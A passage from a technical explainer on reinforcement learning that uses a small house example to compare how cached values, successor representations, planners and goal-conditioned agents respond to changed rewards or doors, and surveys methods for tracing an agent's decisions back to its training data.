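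### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is consistent with the earlier finding that a policy for the house lacks the transitions, because that policy serves one goal and can't be queried with others. The Sokoban agent also has a single goal, so the theorem doesn't cover it either. Sokoban also violates the first assumption, because an agent can't get a box back out of a corner.

The theorem also doesn't establish that an agent uses its model. An agent could look up every action in an enormous table that lists the best action for each combination of history and goal. We could extract an accurate model from its choices, even though it never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

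Within the error bound, the extracted model also describes the real environment, which may differ from what the agent expects. The model could help someone predict what would have happened if the agent had gone right, but to explain why it went left, they would still need to know how the network made the choice.

### Would this work for other agents?

Sokoban made the search for plans unusually easy. The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, so researchers knew where to look for information about each square. A push moves a box by one square, and the network's kernels also work on neighbouring squares. Researchers could guess that a plan would consist of directions for boxes and for the agent, then get the correct labels by letting the agent play.

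Some of these findings extend to other agents. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban agent with a different type of network. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist of their findings, and some of the items could be tested in many agents, such as predicting several steps ahead or revising a bad plan. Another item is finding the plan in the memory of a ConvLSTM layer with a probe that looks at one small area, which can't be tested in the many networks that have no such layer.

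*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes to look for a driving agent's plan and its predictions about surrounding vehicles. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) proposes using the activations of a robot's control model to read a predicted change, such as a mug moving from the table to the robot's arm, and checking that prediction before the robot acts. The check would be useful only if the prediction influences the action.

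If a probe finds no plan, the result is hard to interpret, because the network may represent its plan in a form the probe wasn't trained to detect. For example, a network might plan its route through a house as a sequence of turns. Probes trained to find the rooms it will visit might then find very little, even though the network represents the whole route. In Sokoban, the researchers' first guess about the form of the plan was a good one, but a plan could take many more forms in an agent that works with camera images or a robot's joint angles.

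## What must be recomputed when goals or surroundings change?

If a reward or a door in the small house changes after the agent has learned about the house, some of the agent's stored numbers become wrong. Which ones depends on what it stores. Psychologists and neuroscientists use such changes, known as revaluations, to find out what a person or an animal relies on when choosing, and the same tests work on a program.

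Suppose three agents have learned the original house, and all go left from the hall. The first stores Q-values. The second stores the reward in each room and a successor representation with a row for each action. The third, a planner, stores the transitions and rewards and searches two steps ahead.

We now make one change at a time, and each agent learns about it only where it occurs. If a reward changes, we put the agent straight into that room to collect it. If a door closes, we put the agent in front of it. The agent never walks from the hall to the change. This is what each one then has as its value for going left:

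| Change | Correct Q(S,left) | Cached value | Successor representation | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry reward falls from 10 to 2 | 1.62 | 8.1 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Door from L to the pantry closes | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Closet reward rises from 0 to 20 | 16.2 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 16.2 |

Going right is worth 4.86 throughout, so the agent should go right after either of the first two changes and left after the last.

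The fall in the pantry's reward is a reward revaluation. The agent with cached values lowers its value for the pantry, but its values for L and the hall stay the same until it walks that way again, so it still goes left for a reward that has mostly gone. The agent with a successor representation has a separate entry of 0.81 for the pantry, and it multiplies this by the new reward of 2 to get 1.62.

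Closing the door is a transition revaluation. The agent updates its successor row for L, but the hall's row still has 0.81 for the pantry. That number combines two steps, from the hall to L and from L to the pantry, and the agent cannot correct one of them separately. The planner stores the steps separately, so it needs to change only one.

The rise in the closet's reward is a policy revaluation, because it changes what the agent should do once it is in L. The successor representation has the right reward for the closet but multiplies it by 0, since the old policy never went there.

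Left is still the right action in this case, but now because it leads to the closet. Once in L, the agent compares 0.9 × 20 = 18 for the closet door with 9 for the pantry door, and enters the closet. An explanation based on the successor row would be "left, because it leads to the pantry". That is a faithful account of how the agent chose left, but it is wrong about why left is best and where the agent will go.

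Watching the first move wouldn't reveal this mistake. A better test starts with an office reward of 12, so that going right is worth 9.72 and the agent learns to go right. If the closet's reward then rises to 20, the agent should switch to the left door, but the successor representation still gives 8.1 for left, so the agent still goes right.

### How much work does an update take?

For a fixed policy in an environment with n states, the values are V = Mr, where r is the list of rewards and M = (I − γT)⁻¹ is the successor representation. Computing M from the one-step probabilities T requires inverting an n × n matrix, which takes on the order of n³ multiplications by standard methods.

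If only one state's transitions change, we can correct M without starting again. Let T′ and M′ be the new tables. Then

M′ = M + γM′(T′ − T)M

which we can check by multiplying out. The difference T′ − T is zero except in the row d for the changed state s. Let D(j) = Σ d(k)M(k,j), summed over all states k. This is how much the expected visits to j change because the agent leaves s differently. Solving for M′ gives

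M′(i,j) = M(i,j) + γM(i,s)D(j) / (1 − γD(s))

The division accounts for agents that return to s and meet the change again. There are n² entries to correct, and computing D takes at most another n² multiplications, so the whole update takes on the order of n² operations.

When the pantry door closes and the agent has to use the closet door, d is −1 for the pantry and +1 for the closet. The hall's row has 0.9 for L, so the row's pantry entry becomes 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 and its closet entry becomes 0.81. The agent in the table above failed to make this correction.

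If only rewards change, M stays the same, and one state's value is a sum of n products. If only one reward changes and the agent still has the old value, it can update that value by adding a single product. For the pantry this gives 8.1 + 0.81 × (2 − 10) = 1.62.

| Task, with a fixed policy | Order | With n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute M from the transitions | n³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| Correct M after one state's transitions change | n² | 1,000,000 |
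| Compute one state's value after rewards change | n | 1,000 |

These figures leave out constant factors. The last row requires little computation because the agent has already computed and stored M, which has a million entries.

Finding a new best policy is a different problem, because M counts visits under the old policy. One method is to compute the values, switch each state to its best action and repeat until nothing changes. After the closet's reward rises, the first round still gives V(L) = 9. The agent then switches to the closet door in L, and the second round gives 16.2 for going left. In a large problem, a round can change the action in many states at once, so computing the new values may require another full solve.

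Another method, value iteration, repeatedly applies the equation for the best policy's values to every state. With 1,000 states and four actions, each sweep takes up to 4 million multiplications. At γ = 0.9, guaranteeing that the largest error shrinks by a factor of 1,000 takes 66 sweeps, or up to 264 million multiplications. At γ = 0.99, it takes 688 sweeps and up to nearly 2.8 billion multiplications. Most mazes need far fewer because each action leads to only one or two places.

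A neural network has no comparable formula, because an engineer can't replace one row and leave the rest unchanged. The usual remedy is more training. Starting from the old weights may greatly reduce the training needed, but it's hard to predict by how much.

### Recomputing the table or replaying old steps

Russek and colleagues simulated all three kinds of revaluation in grid mazes, two of them modelled on Tolman's experiments with rats. In the latent learning task, an agent wandered at random through an empty maze and learned a successor representation. The researchers then repeatedly placed it on one square with a reward, so it learned about the reward without walking there. On its first trial from the maze's start, its values gave the shortest path to the reward. An agent with ordinary temporal-difference values failed, even when it could look one step ahead.

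In the detour task, the agent learned a route to a reward, and the researchers then blocked that route. They put the agent next to the barrier until it had learned that it couldn't get through. When they returned it to the start, it still headed for the barrier. Russek and colleagues tried a wide range of parameter settings, and none let an algorithm pass a test it had failed, so the failures come from what the agent stores, not from poor tuning.

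They then proposed two extensions. SR-MB stores one-step transitions and recomputes M before each choice, which solves the detour. But it computes M for the policy it followed in the past, so when the researchers put a larger reward in a corner that the agent had learned to walk away from, it kept going to the smaller one. In the house, SR-MB would get the pantry and the closed door right, but would still give 8.1 after the closet's reward rises.

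Russek and colleagues imposed this restriction for a biological reason. They wanted a model in which the brain predicts future states before it brings in rewards, and finding a new best policy requires the rewards. A program without this restriction can find the new policy by planning.

The other extension, SR-Dyna, builds on Sutton's Dyna, in which an agent replays stored steps between real steps and learns from them again. SR-Dyna uses replay to update a table of expected visits to each state and action, which is much like Yau and colleagues' belief maps. It computes each update as if the agent will next take the best action under the current rewards.

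Suppose the closet's reward has risen to 20 and the agent replays its step from the hall to L, with a learning rate of 0.2. The best action in L is now to take the closet door, so the update lowers the pantry's entry in the row for going left from 0.81 to 0.648 and raises the closet's from 0 to 0.162. The value of going left becomes 0.648 × 10 + 0.162 × 20 = 9.72. After ten such replays it is 15.33, close to the correct 16.2.

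Explanations drawn from this row too early would be misleading. Nothing in the house is random, and the agent will enter the closet every time. But after one replay, the row is a mixture of the old policy and the new one, so it looks like an 80% chance of the pantry and a 20% chance of the closet.

SR-Dyna passed the policy revaluation test after replaying 10,000 samples. When it replayed too few, it still passed the latent learning test, which requires only the new reward, but failed the other two. Dyna-Q, which replays steps to update Q-values directly, failed all three tests without enough replay. So the same agent can make different choices after the same change, depending on how much it has replayed since.

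### Old memories in a learned model

Replay can also keep an agent pursuing an outdated goal. Suppose a planner learns its reward model from 550 stored visits to the pantry, 500 with a reward of 10 and 50 more recent ones with a reward of 2. A model that gives every visit equal weight will predict the average, 9.27. The planner then gives left a value of 7.51 and still goes left. It has an explicit model and searches properly, but most of its data comes from before the change.

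Deleting all the old data would remove what is outdated about the pantry, but the agent could also forget what it learned about the office, which it hasn't visited since the change. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) addresses this problem by removing old samples only from the part of the environment that has changed. The agent isn't told that anything has changed, so it has to infer this from its observations.

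The paper uses a test called Local Change Adaptation, which *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced. An agent first learns a task where one terminal state, T1, gives a reward of 4 and another, T2, gives 2. The reward for T1 then falls to 1, and the agent continues training only in the area around T1, behind a one-way passage. To pass the test, the agent has to head for T2 from all over the environment, including places it hasn't revisited since the change.

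The original test measured how well the agent did once it could train everywhere again. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) points out that most reinforcement learning algorithms, with or without a model, can adapt at that stage. It therefore measures the policy while the agent is still confined to the area around T1. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) makes the test harder by drawing the rewards at random around their averages, so a single low reward may be due to chance. One version also changes the transitions.

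### Keeping several policies

One successor representation fails after the closet's reward rises because it describes only one policy. Barreto and colleagues store several policies, each with its own successor features ψ. When the reward weights w change, the agent calculates the value of each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

π(s) = the action a with the highest value of maxᵢ [ψᵢ(s,a) · w]

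Suppose the agent learned to go left and then into the closet, and kept that policy when it later learned to prefer the pantry. After the closet's reward rises to 20, going left is worth 8.1 under the pantry policy and 16.2 under the closet policy. With generalised policy improvement, the agent uses the higher value, which is correct, and it can cite the closet as the reason.

With 10 stored policies, four actions and 20 features, choosing an action takes 800 multiplications. Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the stored values are accurate, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one. They also proved that it should do well on a new task if the agent has already learned a similar one. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that the features can't express exactly.

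The new policy may still not be the best one. Suppose a corridor passes two rooms that could each give a reward of 5, but one stored policy enters only the first and another enters only the second. Ignoring discounting, the corridor is worth 5 under either policy, so an agent offered 6 elsewhere will skip the corridor. An agent that planned would find that it could enter both rooms and get 10. Stored policies don't help with the closed door either, because the agent learned their successor features when the door was open.

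*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs less computation. Like reward decomposition, it splits values by type of reward, but it also weights the parts by the agent's current needs. The paper cites an experiment in which rats learned to associate one lever with unpleasantly salty water. When researchers induced a state resembling salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced, the rats immediately went to that lever.

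In the earlier version of the house with food and company, going left is worth 4.05 for food and 0 for company, and going right is worth 0.81 and 3.24. If the agent has just eaten and the weight on food falls from 2 to 0.5, the totals become about 2.0 for left and 3.6 for right, so it immediately switches to going right. With 1,000 states and two types of reward, the agent stores 2,000 values instead of the million entries in M.

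This gives the optimal values for a new weighting of the reward types only if the best policy stays the same, although Millidge and colleagues say it does so for any weighting. The separate values describe what the agent collects under the policy it learned them for, so a new weighting that makes the closet attractive would cause the same problem as before.

### Networks that take the goal as an input

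An agent can use a single network that takes a description of the task as an input, instead of storing a list of policies. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses the term "behavioral foundation model" for an agent that trains on transitions without rewards and can then act on many reward functions with no further learning or planning. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applies this approach to a humanoid robot, which can follow a recorded movement or pursue a reward.

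A common version uses two learned functions, F and B. The input z is a list of numbers that stands for the task, and the product F(s,a,z) · B(s′) estimates how often the agent will visit s′ under the policy for z. This is a successor representation that changes with the goal. When someone supplies a new reward function, the agent only has to find z. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some methods do this by linear regression on a few states with known rewards:

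choose z to minimise the average of [R(s) − φ(s) · z]²

where φ(s) is a list of features of the state. The same work reports that such agents reached about 80% of the performance of leading methods that had trained fully on each task, in a set of simulated control problems.

These networks can handle policy revaluation, because a z that favours the closet can produce a policy that enters it. The work of finding good policies is done beforehand, during training, which *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as making the policy for each z at least approximately optimal for the corresponding reward. A closed door would still make F wrong for every goal whose route went through it. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that learning from a fixed dataset can cause errors for actions and states outside that dataset.

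The regression also affects explanations. If the features are food and company, and the closet has neither, its predicted reward is 0 for every z, even if someone enters a reward of 20. The agent will pursue the reward that z represents, which may differ from the one it was given. Explaining its choice therefore requires checking where φ(s) · z differs from the intended reward.

### What people do after a revaluation

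*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested people with short sequences of pictures that led to rewards. The researchers then changed either the rewards or the connections between pictures, and showed people only the later parts of the sequences. People adapted to both changes better than chance, but did better when the rewards had changed. A successor representation combined with some planning would explain this, but a mixture of planning and cached values would not. But *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) reproduced the pattern with a network that recalls individual past events.

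In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested 520 people, who again adapted much better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. However, they did about as well after policy revaluation as after reward revaluation, which a standard successor representation doesn't predict. They may have learned a successor representation for random choices. In the house example, that representation would have 0.405 for both the pantry and the closet, so it would respond to a change in either. Musial and colleagues also couldn't rule out that people were planning, but learned rewards faster than transitions. *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning*, a maze study, found that successor models explained people's choices no better than mixtures of planning and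 cached values. In simulations, the policy behind a successor representation also matters. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) showed in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* that simulated agents learned a rewarded route faster if their earlier, unrewarded exploration had ended at the same place.

### What if the goal were different?

Someone who asks what the agent would do if the pantry's reward were only 2 may mean this trained agent, with the reward changed today. If it uses cached values, it would still go left. Or they may mean an agent that had properly learned the new reward, which would go right. A planner would go right in either case, as soon as its model has the new reward.

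Predicting what an agent will do once it has adapted to a new goal takes the same computation as choosing its actions for that goal. No program can always find the best action under a new goal with less computation than every planner, because the agent could use that program to choose its actions, which would make the program a planner too. Successor features and networks that take a goal as an input can give quick answers, but only because much of the computation was done in advance.

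Even a simple question about one reward can require a new policy. Suppose someone asks how low the pantry's reward would have to be before the agent went right. The successor representation gives a threshold of 6, because 0.81 × 6 = 4.86, the value of going right. That's correct in the original house. If the closet had a reward of 7, the successor representation would still give 6, but the true answer would be "never", because the agent could go left and use the closet instead, for a value of 5.67.

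Explanations can also cite the wrong goal. After the pantry's reward falls to 2, "it goes left because that gives the most reward" is false for the agent with cached values. The correct explanation is that the agent learned to expect a reward of 10, as in the earlier case of the emptied pantry.

The same problem arises for a policy network that doesn't take the reward as an input. If Naderi and colleagues had added their penalty for dying without training another agent, the original Crafter agent would have kept walking into lava. Its behaviour would still have come from the rules it had trained under, so the new penalty couldn't have explained anything it did.

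An agent can take the best action for its current goal even when that goal didn't produce the action. After the closet's reward rises, the agent with cached values goes left, which is the best action, but it does so because of the pantry. To check for this, an experimenter can change a reward so that a different action becomes best, reveal the change to the agent only at the reward's location, and see whether the agent's first move changes. If the move stays the same, the explanation should refer to what the agent learned earlier. If it changes, the current reward affects the choice, but the agent may still be relying on an outdated route, so the experimenter should also try closing a door.

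## Which past experience produced a decision, and what does it cost to find out?

An agent that keeps going left after the pantry's reward has fallen is acting on what it learned earlier. For a very simple learner, we can work out exactly which episodes taught it to go left.

Suppose the agent stores one number for the left door. The number starts at 0, and after each episode the agent moves it halfway towards the return it got. Returns of 10, 0 and 8 take it to 5, then 2.5, then 5.25. Each update halves the weight of everything before it, so the final value is

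10 × 1/8 + 0 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/2 = 1.25 + 0 + 4 = 5.25

The second episode adds nothing to this sum, but without it the agent would have ended with 6.5. So even here there is more than one way to divide the credit:

| Return of the episode | Part of the final value | Change in the value at the time | Amount the final value would lose without the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | +5 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −1.25 |
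| 8 | 4 | +2.75 | 2.75 |

The parts and the changes each add up to 5.25, but the losses add up to 2.75. The losses come closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether an episode produced a value, because they compare the agent with one that never had the experience. This comparison is called leave-one-out attribution.

### Values built on other values

The sum above works because the agent learns from complete returns. Temporal-difference learning uses other estimates instead, which mixes the episodes together.

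Suppose the agent in the house correctly values the pantry at 10 but values room L and the hall at 0. With α = 0.5, an episode that starts in L and goes to the pantry raises V(L) to 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5. In the next episode, the agent walks from the hall to L and then into the empty closet. The first step raises the hall's value, V(S), to 0.5 × 0.9 × 4.5 ≈ 2.03.

Only one episode visited the hall, and it ended without a reward. A different episode raised V(L). Leaving out either episode returns V(S) to 0, so each gets credit for the full 2.03.

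With a table of values, an engineer could at least record how much of each state's value came from the rewards in each episode, and update that record alongside the values. For 500 states and 10,000 episodes, the record would have 5 million entries. But it would attribute none of V(S) to the closet episode, even though V(S) would be 0 without that episode.

In a neural network, the contribution of each past experience can't be recorded as a fixed fraction such as 1/8, because states share weights and the size and direction of each update depend on all the updates before it.

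### The cost of leaving one out

Leave-one-out attribution still has a clear meaning for a network. Let f be something we want to explain, such as the probability of going left. The effect of an episode is

effect = f(trained on everything) − f(trained without the episode)

Measuring each episode's effect on a decision by retraining without it takes one extra training run per episode. If a run takes 10 hours, 1,000 episodes require 10,000 hours of training. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data can differ, and it may take dozens of runs per episode to separate the episode's effect from noise.

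The result can also be zero for every episode. If the agent found the pantry in 50 episodes, leaving out any one of them may change nothing, just as hiding only the lamp changed nothing when the food sign hung over the same door. Leaving out whole groups of similar episodes helps with both problems.

### Grouping the trajectories

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, did this for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and collects no new ones. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in an episode. Their method has five steps:

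1. Use a neural network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, so that similar trajectories get similar lists.
2. Group the trajectories by similarity.
3. Combine the lists into one summary of the whole dataset, and make another summary for the dataset without each group.
4. Train a new policy for each group, using all the data except that group.
5. For the decision in question, find the new policies whose action differs most from the original one. If there are several, choose the group whose removal changes the dataset's summary least.

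The grouping saves a lot of training. These are the sizes that Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, give in a study that tried to reproduce the results:

| Environment | Trajectories | New policies |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 60 | 10 |
| Seaquest, the submarine game | 717 | 8 |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot | 1,000 | 10 |

Grouping the trajectories requires 28 new policies instead of 1,777. The answer is less specific, though, because a group in Seaquest contains about 90 trajectories on average.

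The method retrains the agent instead of estimating the effect of retraining, so there is no estimate to check. But if it trains only one policy per group, a changed action may be due to chance in that training run. Also, if none of the new policies changes its action, they all tie at a difference of zero, and step 5 would still pick a group even though the results give no reason to choose one over another.

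Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked four claims from the original paper. They could only partially confirm three, including that training on fewer trajectories lowers the value of the starting state. They couldn't support the fourth, that people correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision.

In the original human study, which used a simple grid, participants' answers about the factors behind a decision disagreed with the method's attributions 30% of the time on average. Deshmukh and colleagues count these disagreements as human errors and take them as a sign that people need such methods, but some could be the method's mistakes.

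### When the agent collects its own data

Leaving out a recorded trajectory doesn't affect the other recordings. But an agent that learns online collects new data with its current policy, so leaving out an early episode can change all the later ones.

Suppose the left door always gives a return of 10 and the right door 6. The agent starts with a value of 0 for both, takes the door with the higher value, and breaks ties at random. It happens to go left first, which raises that door's value to 5, so it goes left in the next 19 episodes.

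The first episode's effect can be negligible or decisive, depending on whether we hold the later data fixed. If we delete that episode and keep the other 19, the final value falls by about 0.00001. If we delete it and let the agent continue from there, the agent faces a tie again. Half the time it will go right, raise that door's value to 3, and never try the left door.

In the second version, the effect also varies between reruns, so an engineer needs many reruns to estimate it. Each rerun has to collect new data.

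### Scoring the records in one round

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *A Snapshot of Influence* by looking at one round of training at a time. They study PPO, which alternates between collecting a batch of data and updating the policy on it. The batch is fixed within a round, and in most of their experiments it contains 2,048 records, each describing a single step.

Hu and colleagues consider retraining without each record too expensive, so they estimate its effect from gradients. A gradient is the direction in weight space that raises some quantity fastest. The score of a record is

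influence = Σ (gradient of f) · (gradient of the training objective for this record)

where the sum runs over the updates in which PPO used the record. If raising f calls for moving two weights by (2, 1), a record that pushes them by (1, 0) scores 2, and one that pushes them by (−1, 1) scores −1.

For explaining an action, f is the logarithm of that action's probability. For explaining performance, f is a proxy for the expected return. This proxy increases when the policy gives more probability to actions with a positive advantage, meaning actions that seem better than the agent's average.

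In a driving simulator called Highway, Hu and colleagues followed an agent as it learned to slow down when close behind another car. In early rounds, the highest-scoring records were those where slowing down had a positive advantage estimate or another action had a negative one, largely regardless of the traffic. Later, the highest-scoring records came from similar situations, with a car just ahead. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and dominated by noise.

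The answer to "which experience taught the agent to slow down?" therefore depends on the round. Asking only about the last round would give mostly noise, even though the agent had learned to slow down by then.

The scores for return also identified harmful records. In FrozenLake, the most harmful records often had wrong advantage estimates, such as a positive estimate for moving away from the goal.

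To check the scores, Hu and colleagues removed the records with negative scores from a round and retrained from the weights at the start of that round. This mostly raised the return, while removing a similar number of records at random mostly lowered it. The scores were less reliable when ordinary training was going badly. In the ninth round of Highway, where the standard agent's performance dipped, removing the records with negative scores made performance worse.

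Removing harmful records in every round cut the number of rounds needed to match standard training by 20% to 67% across six environments. This is good evidence that the scores can identify harmful data in bulk. It is weaker evidence for the Highway example, because the retraining check used scores for return, not for a particular action. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation, so a high score doesn't show what the agent would have done without the record.

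### Following an influence across rounds

Several of the same researchers return to this problem in *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, October 2026), which defines leave-one-out attribution over several rounds of PPO. They remove one use of a record from one update, then let the rest of training run, so the data that the agent collects can change too.

Instead of doing this for every record, they estimate the result. Let Δ be the change in the network's weights caused by giving the record slightly less weight. Each later update transforms it:

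Δ ← AΔ + BΔ₀

The matrix A describes how a small change in the weights carries through the next update. Δ₀ is the change at the start of the current round, and B describes the effect of the different data that a slightly different policy collects. There is no B term within the record's own round because the batch is already fixed.

In the example with returns of 10, 0 and 8, A is 0.5 and B is 0. The first episode changes the value by 5 at the time, and the next two updates shrink this to 2.5 and then 1.25, which is how much lower the final value would be without that episode. A score based only on the change at the time of learning would stay at 5 and rank the first episode as most important, although the third has a larger effect on the final value.

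Short-term and long-term effects can have opposite signs. In LunarLander, Liu and colleagues found records that seemed harmful at first but improved the agent's behaviour over several rounds. They also found that short-term scores tend to overestimate the long-term value of steps near the end of an episode.

Their main check took 9,600 retrainings for each of two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, to measure the true effect of removing past experience. They picked 100 random groups of 4,096 records each from two consecutive rounds. For each group, they removed the records and retrained 32 times with newly collected data. They repeated the whole test with three random seeds. They used groups because removing a single record usually had too small an effect to detect among the random differences between runs.

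In FrozenLake, which is much smaller, they did measure the effect of removing single records, using 256 retraining runs. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and measured effects. TracIn is the general method behind Hu and colleagues' scores.

| Estimate | Ant, groups | HalfCheetah, groups | FrozenLake, single records |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| RL-IF without the B term | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
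| Full RL-IF | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

For the robots, RL-IF beats TracIn but still predicts poorly. A rank correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ranking. Some of the shortfall may come from noise that remains in the measured effects after averaging over 32 runs.

Accounting for changes in data collection made no difference for the robots but seemed to help in FrozenLake, where the learning rate was 50 times higher. The two weaker FrozenLake estimates have standard errors of about 0.16, so even the order of the three estimates is uncertain.

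Liu and colleagues also prove that the effect of changed data stays small compared with the direct effect on the weights, assuming, among other things, that the learning rate shrinks from round to round. But both the proof and the estimate rely on small changes having small consequences. This fails for the agent with two doors, because one episode determines which door it uses from then on.

These checks also cover only a small part of training. The ones that collected new data spanned two rounds, whereas Liu and colleagues' full training runs for the robots lasted 500 rounds. Engineers don't yet have a tested way to trace a finished agent's decision back to its first hundred episodes.

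The estimates are already useful for training, though. A filtering method based on RL-IF reached the standard agent's performance with 42.8% fewer rollouts on average. Its lookahead is limited to five rounds, and it omits the B term to save computation.

### Agents that keep memories

Another option is to build an agent that stores past experiences and consults them when it acts. If it estimated a door's value by averaging the returns from the three most similar stored episodes, those episodes and their returns would explain the value exactly.

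Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, combine a memory with a neural network. The memory has a limited number of slots, each holding a state and a value. It tends to store states whose value the network estimates badly. To value the current state, the agent finds the closest stored state and computes

V = βV(memory) + (1 − β)V(network)

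The weight β is close to 1 when the stored state is almost the same as the current one, and falls towards 0 as the two states get further apart. If the value from memory is 10, the value from the network is 5 and β = 0.8, the combined value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.

After training, the agent performs the task once while the researchers record the memories it uses and the actions it takes. They drop any memory with β below 0.5, because the network supplied most of the value there. If the agent used a memory several times, they keep the instance with the highest β. This leaves a short list of states and actions in the order the agent reached them.

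In mountain car, a task where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the list shows a few key pushes backwards and forwards. A complete record of the episode would also include every small adjustment between them.

Blakeman and Mareschal tested these lists by giving them to new agents. In two grid worlds, agents with a list from a fully trained agent solved the task in about 250 episodes. Random selections from the memories the agent had used worked almost as well there, but much worse in mountain car. Lists from an agent that was still learning also sped up training, but the new agents often had lower final performance.

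These tests show that the lists contain useful instructions, but not which experience taught the original agent to act as it did. Despite the name "episodic memory", each slot holds only a single state. The slot's value changes with every update, so a value of 10 could come from many visits, and the slot doesn't record when they happened.

The memory may not determine the action either. If the agent has no separate policy, it uses the combined value to choose actions. If it also learns a policy, the combined value only helps to train that policy, as with the critics discussed earlier.

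Blakeman and Mareschal report that, in their earlier work, adding this memory improved the performance of standard algorithms, so an agent with a memory doesn't have to perform worse. But an agent that relied on memory alone would lose the network's ability to generalise to unfamiliar states. The lists are also hard to read when a state consists of many numbers that people can't picture.

Storing complete episodes can take little disk space. Hu and colleagues trained an agent for BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot, for 1,024,000 steps. Each state is a list of 24 numbers, so at four bytes per number, all the states would take up about 98 megabytes. Using them is more demanding, since comparing the current state with every stored one takes about 25 million multiplications per decision. And if the agent chooses actions with a network, the stored episodes don't reveal which of them shaped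 its weights.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Finding out what training changed is easier than finding out which episodes caused the change. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) identifies what training changed in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model that learned to solve maths problems.

Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers can often interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it. If Du and colleagues had trained a separate autoencoder for each stage of training, feature 100 at one stage would not have corresponded to feature 100 at another, so they trained one autoencoder on activations from the original model and all the later versions together. They then measured how much each feature's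 average activation changed over 13 saved versions.

Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that became stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the marks around formulas, and breaks between paragraphs or steps. Features for the objects and units in a problem became weaker.

To test whether the stronger features mattered, the researchers added them to the original model's activations. They counted an answer as a "strict" success only if it was correct and in the required format.

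| Model | Strict accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Original with features added | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Accuracy changed much less when the researchers ignored the format, so most of the early improvement came from presenting answers in a form the grader could recognise. By these figures, adding the features recovers the whole gain in strict accuracy, although the figure in the abstract is around 80%.

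Longer training had a larger effect: after another 2,000 steps, accuracy without regard to format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also looked at 29 problems that a related model solved only after reinforcement learning. The original version could solve all of them when given 64 attempts at each, which suggests that training mainly made existing solutions more likely.

This explains what the model learned, but not which practice answers it learned from. Many sets of answers could have strengthened the same formatting features, since any correct answer in the right format would earn the reward.

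An engineer could try to trace the strengthening of a feature to particular answers by using the feature's strength as f in an influence score, then looking for the answers that increased it. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. If the model produced new answers at every step, the score would have to cover up to 50 future rounds of data collection, while Liu and colleagues' filtering method covers five.
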